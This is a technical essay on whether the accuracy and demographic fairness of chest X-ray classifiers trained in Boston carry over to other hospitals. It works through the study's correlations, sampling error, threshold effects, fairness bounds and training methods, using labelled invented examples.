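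For the outside test, the researchers merged the five other datasets. They chose the threshold that maximised F1 separately for each dataset, label, training method and attribute, so the fairness gaps could be quite different at a hospital that kept the Boston threshold.

### Correlations for accuracy and fairness

Yang and colleagues describe the correlation between ID and OOD AUROC as high in all 16 combinations. They plot the 16 values but do not state them in the text. The results overlap considerably, because overall AUROC for a label such as effusion is much the same measurement whether the researchers then compare men with women or old patients with young ones. The 16 results are therefore closer to four separate confirmations, one for each label.

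The fairness gaps gave a mixed result.

| Correlation between ID and OOD fairness gaps | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Positive and at least 0.5 | 8 |

The correlations the paper quotes range from −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race to 0.98 for effusion by age.

If a model's Boston gap is one standard deviation below the average of all the models, a straight-line fit predicts that its outside gap will be R standard deviations below the average there, where R is the correlation between the two gaps. For effusion by age, a buyer who picks such a model can expect its outside gap to be almost as far below average. For pneumothorax by sex and race, the buyer should expect an outside gap half a standard deviation larger than average, which is worse than the expected result of picking a model at random.

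The paper's heading for this result, "Local fairness does not transfer under distribution shift", is too strong for these numbers. The text below it is more careful, reporting no consistent correlation. The eight stronger correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, since 30 unrelated models would produce a correlation of 0.5 or more only about once in 400 tries. A small fairness gap at the first hospital predicts a small gap elsewhere well for some labels and attributes and poorly for others, and a buyer can't tell from the Boston data alone which ones it predicts well.

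### The Pareto front

Few buyers would choose a model on fairness alone, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the trade-off between AUROC and the fairness gap. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model has both a higher AUROC and a smaller gap. The researchers call a model "locally optimal" if it is on the front for the training hospital's data.

The four models below are invented.

| Model | Boston AUROC | Boston gap | Outside AUROC | Outside gap |
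|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 10 | 0.78 | 5 |
| B | 0.85 | 4 | 0.77 | 9 |
| C | 0.82 | 3 | 0.74 | 8 |
| D | 0.83 | 6 | 0.75 | 4 |

In Boston, A, B and C are on the front, but D is not, because B is both more accurate and fairer. At the outside hospitals, every AUROC falls by exactly 0.08, so accuracy in Boston perfectly predicts the models' accuracy ranking there. But the front now consists of A and D, because A is both more accurate and fairer than B and C. D, which a buyer would reasonably have rejected based on the Boston figures, is now the fairest of the four.

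For cardiomegaly by race, the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in Boston often did not have the best trade-offs on the outside data. The paper shows further examples for other labels and attributes. In Boston, some models nearly closed a 20-point fairness gap between age groups for cardiomegaly while keeping a similar AUROC. A buyer who accepted that small loss of accuracy could not count on the model staying fair at another hospital.

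The Pareto result is weaker evidence than the correlations, though. Only a few of the models are on a front, and a tiny change in either measure can move one off it. Some were probably on the Boston front partly by luck and would have dropped off on a second sample of Boston films too. Dropping off the front also does not show how much worse a model has become. Its fairness gap could have grown by one point or by fifteen.

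### Signed gaps and the size of a gap

The meaning of a negative correlation depends on whether the plotted gaps are signed. If they are, a positive gap could mean that a model misses a larger share of ill Black women than of ill White men, and a negative gap could mean the reverse.

| Model | Boston gap | Outside gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 0 |
| 2 | +3 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | −6 |

Every gap falls by six points, so the correlation between the signed gaps in Boston and outside is 1. But a buyer who wants equal error rates cares about the size of the gap. The sizes are 6, 3 and 0 points in Boston and 0, 3 and 6 outside, so their correlation is −1 and the fairest model in Boston is the least fair outside.

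The paper's text does not specify whether the plots show signed gaps or only their sizes. Yang and colleagues report a gap of −0.1% for one model, which must be signed, but they also select models with the "minimum" gap, which makes sense only for sizes. If the plots show sizes, a uniform shift like the one above could have produced some of the five negative correlations. If they show signed gaps, some of the eight strong positive correlations may be less useful to a buyer than they look.

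### How many models and how many patients

The paper gives a p-value with each of the two quoted correlations, and from these one can work out roughly how many models are in each plot. The test statistic is

t = R √[(n − 2)/(1 − R²)]

where n is the number of models. For pneumothorax by sex and race, R is −0.50 and p is 0.0044, which requires an n of about 30. For effusion by age, p is 3.0 × 10⁻³⁶ and n is about 50. These numbers are inferences, and they are puzzling, because the researchers trained 216 models for each combination and describe testing all of them. They may have averaged over seeds or left out inaccurate models, as they did in another analysis, where they dropped models with a validation AUROC below 0.7.

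With n known, a 95% interval for R follows from a standard transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + R)/(1 − R)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For R = −0.50 and 30 models, z is −0.55 with a standard error of 0.19, which gives a 95% interval for R of roughly −0.73 to −0.17. The negative correlation is probably real for these models and films, but it could be anywhere from weak to strong. If several of the models differ only in their random seed, they are not independent, and the interval should be wider. For effusion by age, the interval is about 0.96 to 0.99.

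The interval also doesn't account for which patients happened to be in the test set. Only about 75 of the Boston test films show a Black woman with a pneumothorax, and some of those films may be of the same woman. If a model misses the pneumothorax in half of these films, the standard error of its gap is about 6 percentage points. For effusion by age, the standard error is about 2 points, and the gaps can reach 30 points.

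Because all the models were tested on the same 75 films, part of this error is common to every model and does not affect the correlation, but the rest does. Models that happen to do well on these films would look fair in Boston, and the models might rank differently on films from another 75 women. The outside measurement has the same problem, because the Stanford collection has only about 270 films of Black women with pneumothorax. The best-known example of fairness not carrying over to a new hospital comes from the comparison with the fewest ill patients, so its exact value deserves little weight.

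### One outside collection from very different hospitals

The eight combinations that involve race cover only one pair of hospitals, Boston and Stanford. Race labels from more countries might not help much. *Lost in Translation* (2026) trained networks on US data to predict a patient's sex, age or race from a chest film, then tested them on seven collections from other countries. The sex and age networks carried over well, but the race networks did not. The paper suggests that what these networks detect as race may not be a consistent feature outside the US. If so, a racial gap measured in Boston may have no clear counterpart in Alicante or Hanoi.

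Age and sex are available for all five outside collections, but Stanford supplies most of the relevant films there too. The false negative rate (FNR) depends only on films of ill patients, and by the disease rates in the paper, Stanford supplies about 79% of the outside films with effusion, 68% of those with pneumothorax and 60% of those with cardiomegaly. VinDr-CXR contributes fewer than 50 of the roughly 28,000 films with pneumothorax, so a model could miss every pneumothorax in Hanoi without visibly changing the overall FNR.

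Merging also confounds age with hospital. The table shows where the youngest and oldest groups in the merged collection come from. It omits SIIM, which has labels only for pneumothorax.

| Source | Films, age 18–40 | Films, age 80–100 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41% | 51% |
| NIH | 41% | 1% |
| PadChest | 17% | 47% |
| VinDr-CXR | 1% | under 1% |

An age gap in the merged data is partly a gap between hospitals. For example, a model might miss more illness on Spanish films than on NIH films, but miss it equally often in old and young patients at each hospital. In the merged data it would seem to miss more illness in the old, because nearly half of the oldest patients are Spanish and hardly any are from the NIH. The distortion should be modest for effusion, given Stanford's share of the ill patients. No buyer has this mix of patients, and the correlation at a single hospital could be higher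 or lower than the merged one.

### Networks, labels and specialties outside the main experiment

The 16 correlations describe one architecture trained at one hospital. A buyer usually compares products from different developers, which may differ in architecture and pretraining data. Miller and colleagues found that the line relating ID to OOD accuracy was different for pretrained wildlife models than for models trained from scratch, so a mixed set of products could show a weaker correlation than 3,456 versions of DenseNet-121. The random settings probably also produced some poor models, so the correlation is likely lower among the few good models a buyer would consider.

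The count of five negative and three weak correlations comes from the models trained in Boston. Yang and colleagues also trained models on CheXpert and used some of them to examine individual changes in fairness in Boston.

The choice of labels also matters. The researchers picked these four partly because models detect them accurately in MIMIC-CXR but have large fairness gaps. Findings that models detect poorly, such as pneumonia, might behave differently in both accuracy and fairness. The researchers also trained models on 14 labels at once, using ERM, DANN and CDANN, and the results mirrored those of the single-label models. The comparisons described for this experiment cover how much the models encode about patients, the size of the fairness gaps, and the trade-off between fairness and AUROC, but all of them are within Boston.

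The researchers also tested models on skin and eye images. On 32,259 skin images from several countries, the gaps in FPR by age and sex were below 2 points. On 6,800 eye images, the FNR for retinopathy differed by 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and by 3 points between the sexes. In both specialties, the researchers trained and tested on the same collection, so these experiments show that gaps exist and that training can reduce them, but not whether fairness carries over to new hospitals. For skin, the better evidence on that question is still the age gap that Schrouff and colleagues found in Colombia, Australia and New Zealand.

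### Later tests of the accuracy result

The closest thing to an independent replication of the accuracy result comes from breast imaging. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for use in many tasks. The study trained only a simple linear classifier on top of each unchanged network, using one source of mammograms for each task, and then tested it on other public collections. It used 15 collections in total, from 12 countries or regions.

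The three tasks were to predict breast density, the radiologist's BI-RADS category (a rating of how suspicious an examination looks) and whether the patient had cancer. The correlations below are Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranks rather than their scores.

| Task | Training source | Rank correlation, ID and mean OOD AUROC | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS category | Vietnam | 0.89 | −0.092 |
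| Breast density | United States | 0.76 | −0.092 |
| Cancer | Australia | 0.61 | +0.017 |

All three correlations are positive, with a different kind of image and much more varied networks. They are imprecise because there are only 15 models. The same transformation as before gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 0.96 for BI-RADS and 0.1 to 0.9 for cancer.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weak cancer result to labels that mean different things in different collections. Some come from a biopsy-like clinical outcome or its proxy, and others from the radiologist's own rating. The ID test is another likely cause, because it contained only 44 examinations with cancer, which gives an AUROC of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.04. The models' mean outside scores range only from 0.53 to 0.72, so much of the Australian ranking may be due to chance.

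Averaging over the outside collections also hides some changes in the models' ranking. The two best models for cancer, MaMA and Mammo-FM, averaged 0.718 and 0.714. Mammo-FM was better on some collections, including a large British one, and MaMA was better on others, including one from Iraq, so a hospital in either country could not have used the averages to choose between them.

Some chest radiograph results point the other way. In a small example, *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) compared five models and found that the one its author had designed for robustness ranked fourth on ID data but first on outside data. The author takes this as evidence of a necessary trade-off between ID and outside performance. However, the top four models differed very little on ID data, with AUROCs between 0.923 and 0.929 for cardiomegaly. The fifth, an ordinary network, had an AUROC of 0.815 and also lost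 the most performance on outside data, on average across findings. These results are compatible with a strong overall correlation between ID and outside performance and an unpredictable order among the best models.

Rafferty and Rajan found unstable rankings among seven architectures, which is harder to reconcile with the 2024 study. Yang and colleagues report that the models with good AUROC in Boston also performed satisfactorily at outside hospitals. In MIT's own account of the research, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton also reports that overall accuracy remained high.

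Part of the explanation may be how Rafferty and Rajan prepared the data, including their use of the unreliable labels for pneumonia and lung cancer. Their study tested seven models rather than thousands, so it is much weaker evidence about ranking. But it is a warning that data preparation can destroy the relation, and buyers seldom know how a developer prepared the data.

### Later tests of the fairness result

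Researchers have followed up less on fairness. The 2025 review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* noted that the field still lacked comprehensive fairness benchmarks for foundation models and that many evaluations of these models had not measured fairness.

Newer models that learn from images paired with text can also combine high accuracy with poor fairness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six such models and found a similar pattern of differences between age groups on the Boston test films, though the details varied by model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model detected effusion with an AUROC of 0.938 on 666 Stanford films, at or above the level of radiologists, but had substantially larger gaps between patient groups than the radiologists had.

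These studies show that gaps persist, but they do not show whether models ranked by fairness at one hospital would rank the same way at a second. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares several ways of adapting such models, but it uses only X-rays from Boston and compares AUROCs between groups, not error rates.

The choice of labels can change the size of measured fairness gaps, which complicates any future replication. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025) measured these gaps in several chest radiograph models, using both the standard CheXpert labels and labels extracted by a large language model. For every architecture, the gaps were smaller with the language model's labels but did not disappear. Labelling also differed between the collections in the 2024 study, so some of the change in fairness between Boston and the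 outside data may have come from the labels rather than the models' behaviour.

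## Why accuracy carries over more reliably than fairness

A fairness gap compares the error rates of two groups, so it changes at a new hospital only if one group's rate changes more than the other's. Let e₁ and e₂ be the groups' error rates at the first hospital (either FNRs or FPRs), and let Δe₁ and Δe₂ be how much each rises at the second. Then

gap at the second hospital = (e₁ + Δe₁) − (e₂ + Δe₂) = gap at the first hospital + (Δe₁ − Δe₂)

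Yang and colleagues used this identity to break down the gaps of individual models. They trained one of these, an ERM model, on Stanford films to recognise "No Finding" and tested it on Boston films. At Stanford, its FPR was almost the same for women and men. In Boston, its FPR was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women, but only 0.8 points higher for men. The gap in Boston was therefore 3.2 points, with the model calling ill women healthy more often than ill men.

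The paper gives the Stanford gap as −0.1 points, but −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 is 3.0, not the published 3.2. A Stanford gap of +0.1 would give the right total. The paper probably mixes two sign conventions, because it writes the identity for measures such as the true-negative rate (1 − FPR), whose gaps have the opposite sign to FPR gaps. Rounding could explain the discrepancy only if every figure were at the edge of its rounding range. The Stanford gap was not statistically significant, so the conclusion is the same with either sign.

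The researchers repeated this breakdown for other labels and patient characteristics, and each time the difference between Δe₁ and Δe₂ made up a significant part of the external gap. Because the identity is only arithmetic, it shows that the women's rate rose more but doesn't explain why.

Fairness carries over less reliably than accuracy because it depends on how a model's errors are divided between groups. If every model becomes about 5 points less accurate at a new hospital, the ranking by accuracy stays the same however the extra errors are divided, but the ranking by fairness may change.

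### A model that is fair at only one hospital

The linear model from which Miller and colleagues derived their accuracy line illustrates this. In that model, the probit of a classifier's accuracy at the second hospital is a fixed slope times the probit of its accuracy at the first. Suppose each patient group has its own slope, 0.9 for group 1 and 0.7 for group 2. This could happen if the standard deviation of the random variation in films were larger at the second hospital, by 11% for group 1 and 43% for group 2, perhaps because more of group 2's films came from portable machines. The slopes and the four classifiers below are invented.

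| Model | First hospital, group 1 | First hospital, group 2 | Gap, in points | Second hospital, group 1 | Second hospital, group 2 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 87.6% | 81.5% | 6 |
| B | 88% | 92% | 4 | 85.5% | 83.7% | 2 |
| C | 85% | 85% | 0 | 82.5% | 76.6% | 6 |
| D | 83% | 87% | 4 | 80.5% | 78.5% | 2 |

If the groups are the same size, A and B both have an average accuracy of 90% at the first hospital and about 84.5% at the second. C and D fall from 85% to about 79.5%. Accuracy at the first hospital therefore predicts accuracy at the second almost perfectly. But the two models that were perfectly fair at the first hospital have the largest accuracy gaps at the second, and the correlation between gap sizes at the two hospitals is close to −1. In this linear model, a classifier is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients, so its accuracy gaps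 are also its gaps in FNR and FPR.

Suppose a model is right for 88% of group 1 at the first hospital. To be perfectly fair at the second hospital, it would need to be right for 93.5% of group 2 at the first. A buyer who wanted equal error rates would probably reject such a model because of its 5.5-point gap at the first hospital.

The signed gaps (group 2's accuracy minus group 1's) do keep their order. They are 0, 4, 0 and 4 points at the first hospital and about −6, −2, −6 and −2 at the second. A buyer who knew that group 2 would lose more accuracy could therefore have chosen B or D. The order of the signed gaps would change only if moving to the new hospital affected some models' gaps differently from others'. The illustration shows that models can keep their accuracy ranking while their fairness ranking changes, but it is not evidence that real radiograph models follow a separate line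 for each group.

### Averages and differences

Even if both properties carried over perfectly, a study would probably find a weaker correlation for fairness. A better model is usually better for both groups. This advantage remains when one averages the two groups' accuracies, but cancels out when one subtracts them. Suppose that, across many models, each group's accuracy has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracies is c. Then

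variance of the average = s²(1 + c)/2

variance of the difference = 2s²(1 − c)

If s is 3 points and c is 0.95, the standard deviation across models is about 3 points for average accuracy but only 0.9 points for the gap. There is little true difference in fairness between the models for a study to detect.

Chance makes this worse. Suppose that the limited number of test patients adds an independent random error to each group's measured accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 point. This error adds 0.5 to the variance of the average and 2 to the variance of the difference. If the true values are identical at the two hospitals and the errors are equally large at both, the measured correlation is

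true variance / (true variance + error variance)

This gives 8.8/(8.8 + 0.5) = 0.95 for average accuracy and 0.9/(0.9 + 2) = 0.31 for the fairness gap. A researcher would see a strong correlation for accuracy and a weak one for fairness, even though both had carried over perfectly.

This is a plausible partial explanation for the 2024 study's results, but applying the formula to its 16 combinations requires knowing how much the models' true gaps varied in each. The effect should be small where gaps vary widely, as they did for cardiomegaly by age in Boston, because chance errors of a few points would barely change the models' ranking.

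The size of the chance error is easier to estimate. If a model misses a share p₁ of the n₁ ill patients in one group and p₂ of the n₂ in the other, the standard error of its FNR gap is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

If a model misses half of the pneumothorax cases in both Black women and White men, the standard error of the gap between their miss rates is about 6 points. Most of that error comes from having only about 75 films of Black women with pneumothorax. If the overall pneumothorax rate of 3.4% applied to both groups, there would be about 170 such films of Black women and 610 of White men, and the standard error would fall to 4.3 points, even with fewer cases in total.

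Two models tested on the same films share part of this error. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the difference between their measured gaps has a standard error of

6 × √[2(1 − ρ)]

With a ρ of 0.8, this is 3.8 points, so two equally fair models can easily seem 4 points apart.

The shared part of the error moves every model's signed gap by roughly the same amount, so it can reverse the order of the gaps' sizes, as the different slopes did for models A to D. An unlucky sample of Black women with pneumothorax could have contributed to the negative correlation of −0.50 if the study plotted the gaps' sizes. The part of the error that differs between models cannot make the correlation negative by itself, because independent errors only move a correlation towards zero.

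Fairness measurements are unstable outside medicine too. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, trained one model on each of several standard datasets and repeatedly measured each model's fairness on random samples of 1,000 cases. The results varied widely between samples even though the models never changed.

### The choice of threshold

The 2024 study compared AUROC, which needs no threshold, with error rates at the threshold that maximises F1. That threshold depends partly on how common the label is.

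Suppose a model for "No Finding" gives scores that average 2 for healthy patients, 0.1 for ill women and −0.1 for ill men, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Two hospitals each have equal numbers of men and women, who are equally likely to be ill. The hospitals differ only in their share of healthy patients, which is 10% at the first and 40% at the second, close to the actual figures for Stanford and Boston.

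| | 10% healthy | 40% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that maximises F1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Ill women whom the model calls healthy | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| Ill men whom the model calls healthy | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| Gap, in points | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The gap more than doubles, although the model scores every kind of patient as before and its AUROC is the same at both hospitals. When healthy patients are more common, F1 is highest at a lower threshold, which also causes the model to label more ill patients as healthy. More ill women than ill men have scores between 1.0 and 1.7, so the women's error rate rises more.

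Something similar probably happened to the Stanford model. In the earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues attribute the model's higher FPRs in Boston to a shift in the operating point. They also say the model became worse for both sexes. But with a lower threshold, a model recognises more healthy patients and also has a higher FPR, so the higher FPRs do not prove that the model performed worse on Boston films, or worst on women's films.

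The threshold can change a fairness gap, and apparently did in this example, but how much it contributed to the weak and negative correlations is unknown. Researchers could find out by repeating the comparison with each model's threshold fixed, or by comparing the groups' AUROCs at both hospitals instead of their error rates. They could also check whether each model's overall FNR carries over as well as its AUROC does. If the FNR carries over less well, the threshold explains part of the contrast between accuracy and fairness.

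### Disease rates within each group

Between hospitals, disease rates often change more for some groups than for others. At a fixed threshold, this alone cannot change a group's FNR or FPR, provided that the group's ill patients look the same at both hospitals and its healthy patients do too. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* and showed that the AUROC within each group also stays the same.

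Other fairness measures can change a lot. The example below uses the effusion rates from the 2024 study and a hypothetical model that misses 20% of effusions and wrongly flags 10% of patients without one, in both age groups and at both hospitals.

| | Boston, age 18–40 | Boston, age 80–100 | Stanford, age 18–40 | Stanford, age 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with effusion | 8.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 44.2% |
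| Patients whom the model flags | 15.7% | 31.7% | 28.9% | 40.9% |
| Flagged patients who have effusion | 41% | 78% | 75% | 86% |

Demographic parity compares the second row between groups, and the gap is 16 points in Boston and 12 at Stanford. Predictive parity compares the third row, which shows how often a positive result is correct. That gap falls from 37 points to 12. The equalised-odds gap is zero throughout. Asiaee and Aryan also proved that a useful model with demographic parity at one set of disease rates will lose it at another, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly.

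Disease rates can still affect FNR and FPR gaps indirectly. They change the threshold if the hospital resets it to maximise F1. A higher rate may also reflect a different mix of cases, for example if doctors at one hospital record many small effusions that doctors at the other would ignore. The ill patients would then no longer look the same at both hospitals, and the theorem would not apply. This second effect is plausible for chest radiographs because labelling differs so much between collections, but the 2024 study did not isolate it.

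Disease rates also matter during training. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model must give up more accuracy to achieve demographic parity when labels and groups are more strongly correlated. For the oldest and youngest patients in the table, the correlation between being old and having an effusion is about 0.29 in Boston and 0.18 at Stanford. A model that strikes the best balance on one dataset may therefore not do so on another. Equalised odds has no such theoretical limit, because a perfect classifier would satisfy it whatever the disease rates were. However, Roh and colleagues found the same pattern for equalised odds in their experiments, where the classifiers were imperfect.

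Yang and colleagues balanced the test films by age, race and disease rate. This narrowed some gaps, such as the race gap for "No Finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly, but significant gaps remained. They conclude that disease rates are only one of several causes.

According to the theorem, equalizing disease rates alone cannot have narrowed these gaps at a fixed threshold. Matching ages across races is a likely reason the racial gaps narrowed. Suppose a model calls 25% of ill young patients and 5% of ill old patients healthy, whatever their race. If 30% of the ill Black patients and 15% of the ill White patients are young, the overall FPR is 11% for Black patients and 8% for White patients. Giving both races the same age distribution removes this 3-point gap. A new threshold chosen on the balanced films, or chance, could also have narrowed some gaps.

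The balancing used Boston films, so it helps explain why gaps exist there but not why they change elsewhere. It does suggest one possible reason for the changes, which is that if part of a racial gap reflects the patients' ages, the gap will change at any hospital where the ages differ.

### When a fairness gap should carry over

A gap carries over if the new hospital affects both groups alike. If both groups had a slope of 0.7 in the earlier illustration, model A would remain perfectly fair and model B's gap would grow only from 4 points to 4.3. A new X-ray machine might have this effect if the hospital used it for all its patients, but not if it used the machine mainly for patients too ill to stand.

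The ranking of models can carry over even when the groups are affected differently, provided the change in the gap is similar for every model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the models' signed gaps at the first hospital, and τ the standard deviation of Δe₁ − Δe₂ across the models. If a model's gap at the first hospital is unrelated to how much the gap changes, the correlation between hospitals is

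R = 1 / √[1 + (τ/σ)²]

An R of 0.98, as for effusion by age, means that τ is about a fifth of σ, so the gaps varied about five times as much across models as the changes in those gaps did. An R of 0.5 would mean that the changes varied 1.7 times as much as the original gaps.

This formula can't produce a negative correlation. For signed gaps to be negatively correlated, the shift must more than cancel the original differences between models. For example, if one model's gap is 2 points larger than another's at the first hospital, it would have to be smaller than the other's, on average, at the second.

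Gaps are more likely to keep their order if they are large and their cause exists at both hospitals. One possible cause of the age gap for effusion is that the network uses signs of age to make its prediction. The odds of effusion are 5.1 times as high in the oldest patients as in the youngest in Boston, and 2.1 times as high at Stanford. A network that relies more on this pattern will tend to miss more effusions in young patients and have a larger age gap at both hospitals. Chance also affects this gap less than the pneumothorax gap by sex and race, because both age groups include many more patients with effusion than the 75 or so Black women with pneumothorax.

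However, a shared pattern of disease rates is not enough to make fairness carry over. White men's odds of pneumothorax are 3.0 times those of Black women in Boston and 2.1 times at Stanford. The Stanford ratio is the same as for effusion by age, yet the correlation between the two hospitals' fairness gaps is −0.50 for pneumothorax and strong for effusion. The small number of Black women with pneumothorax may explain some of this difference. But effusion by age has a plausible shared cause, more patients with the disease, and probably a wider range of gaps, so its strong correlation does not show which of these matters most.

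Comparing pneumothorax predictions across age groups would be a better test. In Boston, the condition is about equally common in young and old patients (3.6% and 3.0%), so a network trained there gains little from using age to predict it. At Stanford, the rates are 12.5% and 5.0%. If shared disease patterns are the main reason that fairness carries over, fairness should carry over less well for pneumothorax than for effusion.

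### Limits on how much fairness can change

Several groups have tried to calculate how unfair a model could become under a limited shift. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived upper bounds for several measures of fairness. For demographic parity, when only disease rates change,

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

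where B₁ and B₂ are the largest possible changes in the two groups' disease rates, and TPR is the true-positive rate.

For the invented effusion model above, TPR − FPR is 0.7 in both age groups. From Boston to Stanford, the effusion rate rises by 18.9 points in the young and 13.2 in the old. The bound therefore allows the demographic parity gap to rise from 16 points to 38.5, but the gap falls to 12. The bound is loose because it ignores the direction of the changes, and here the share of positive predictions rises in both groups. Chen and colleagues found that the bound was much closer when the groups moved in opposite directions.

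A separate bound applies to equal opportunity when the mix of images changes but the relation from image to diagnosis does not. It depends on the range of possible true positive rates (TPRs) for each group. If one group's TPR could be anywhere from 75% to 85% and the other's from 70% to 90%, the gap can't exceed 15 points. These ranges are hard to find for a hospital that has not tested the model.

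To see how tight the bounds are in practice, the researchers used about 1.6 million US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the groups. They trained classifiers on one state's data and tested them in other states, or in the same state four years later.

| Shift | Fairness measure | How the bound compared with the actual change |
|---|---|---|
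| Between states | Equal opportunity | Too high, but closer for accurate classifiers |
| Between states | Demographic parity | Useful only at some thresholds |
| 2014 to 2018 | Demographic parity | Too high, but of the right order of magnitude |

These shifts only approximately met the assumptions, so the results are fairly encouraging for census data. Hospitals are a harder case because images and disease rates usually change together. Chen and colleagues state that one cannot simply combine their bounds for such cases without knowing more about the distributions in between.

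Ehyaei and colleagues take the opposite case from Asiaee and Aryan. They keep the numbers of ill and healthy patients in each group fixed and let the images change, as they might with a new scanner. Their method searches all the datasets within a chosen distance of the test data for the one on which the model would be least fair. If the fairness gap is acceptable even there, the method certifies the model's fairness for every dataset within that distance. But the developer has to choose the distance and cannot know whether it is large enough without data from the second hospital.

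*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds a model's average loss, a measure of its error, on any dataset that is close to the training data and has each label equally common in every group. On six datasets, the bounds were tight when only the proportions of groups and labels changed. When everything about the data could change, the paper calls them only non-trivial. The requirement that labels be equally common across groups also rules out most hospitals, including Boston and Stanford, where effusion is much more common in older patients.

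*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) derives a sufficient condition for fairness to carry over and bases a training method on it. The condition depends on an assumption about how examples within the same group relate to one another, and the method needs well-chosen ways to alter the training images.

If a model misses at most 5% of ill patients in every group at the new hospital, its FNR gap there cannot exceed 5 percentage points, whatever the shift. Kang and colleagues use the same reasoning to turn a bound on errors into a bound on equalised odds. A model that stays accurate enough for every group must therefore stay nearly fair. High overall accuracy does not guarantee this, because a small group can have a high error rate without much effect on the overall rate.

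## Choosing and training models for fairness at an unseen hospital

A developer with data from one hospital can measure each model's fairness gap there, but models often rank differently on fairness at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared other measurements a developer can make at the first hospital and found that the best guide to fairness elsewhere was demographic encoding, which is how well a disease model's internal features predict a patient's age, sex or race.

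### Age, sex and race in a model's features

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest film, which radiologists usually cannot do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise self-reported race on films from Boston, Stanford and Emory University. The AUROC for each racial group was 0.97 to 0.99 on the training source and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two.

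Differences in body mass index or disease did not explain how the networks recognised race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55 at Stanford, and the disease labels alone reached 0.61 in Boston. The information was also spread across the image, so a developer cannot remove it simply by cropping. One ninth of a film was usually enough to identify race, and networks still recognised it on films so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

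Gichoya and colleagues mostly trained their networks to predict race. A network trained to detect disease could in principle discard that information, so Yang and colleagues tested for it with a probe. A DenseNet-121 turns each film into a list of 1,024 features, and its last layer combines these into a disease score. The researchers froze the network, removed the last layer, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the patient's group from the features. The regression's AUROC on test films measures how strongly the features encode the group. The best ERM models strongly encoded age, sex and race, although ERM does not reward a model for identifying them.

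A probe has to learn about groups rather than particular patients, so *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray foundation models, averaged each patient's features over all their X-rays and scored every patient with a probe fitted to other patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one such model with three radiologists on 480 X-rays from Boston and found that the model's features revealed more about age, sex and race than the radiologists could infer.

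Some encoding of age is unavoidable because effusions are more common in older patients. In Boston, 31.0% of patients over 80 have an effusion, compared with 8.1% of those under 40. Even if a model's only feature were the correct diagnosis, that feature would predict which of these two age groups a patient belongs to with an AUROC of ½ + ½(0.310 − 0.081) = 0.61.

Among the Boston models, stronger encoding went with larger fairness gaps. The paper quotes five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute.

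| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and Boston gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

The p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from roughly 24 to 34 models, so the weakest correlation's true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.80. The models also differed in training method and settings, so something other than encoding may have affected both quantities.

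### How the training methods work

ReSample draws training films so that every group appears equally often. GroupDRO instead concentrates on the group with the largest error. If L_g is the average training loss in group g, it looks for the model that minimises

max over groups of L_g

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g) after every training step, where L_g is the group's loss and η controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.7 and 0.3 and η = 0.5, their weights become 0.55 and 0.45, so the group with the higher loss has more influence on the next step.

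DANN acts on the features. A second network tries to predict the patient's group from them, and the disease network trains to minimise

L_disease − λ · L_group

where L_group is the second network's loss. The minus sign rewards features that make the group hard to predict, and λ sets how much this counts compared with diagnosis. CDANN does the same but takes the diagnosis into account, so that it hides the group among ill patients and among healthy patients separately.

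This difference matters when disease rates vary between groups. In the effusion example, DANN would penalise even a perfect detector, because the correct diagnosis is itself a clue to age. CDANN would not, because a perfect detector gives the same output for all patients with the same diagnosis. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. In one test, the researchers removed half of the Stanford films of women with oedema (fluid in the lungs), which left an oedema rate of 20.5% in women and 30.9% in men. A model whose output revealed nothing about sex would have to flag both sexes equally often, so it would flag some women without oedema or miss some men with it.

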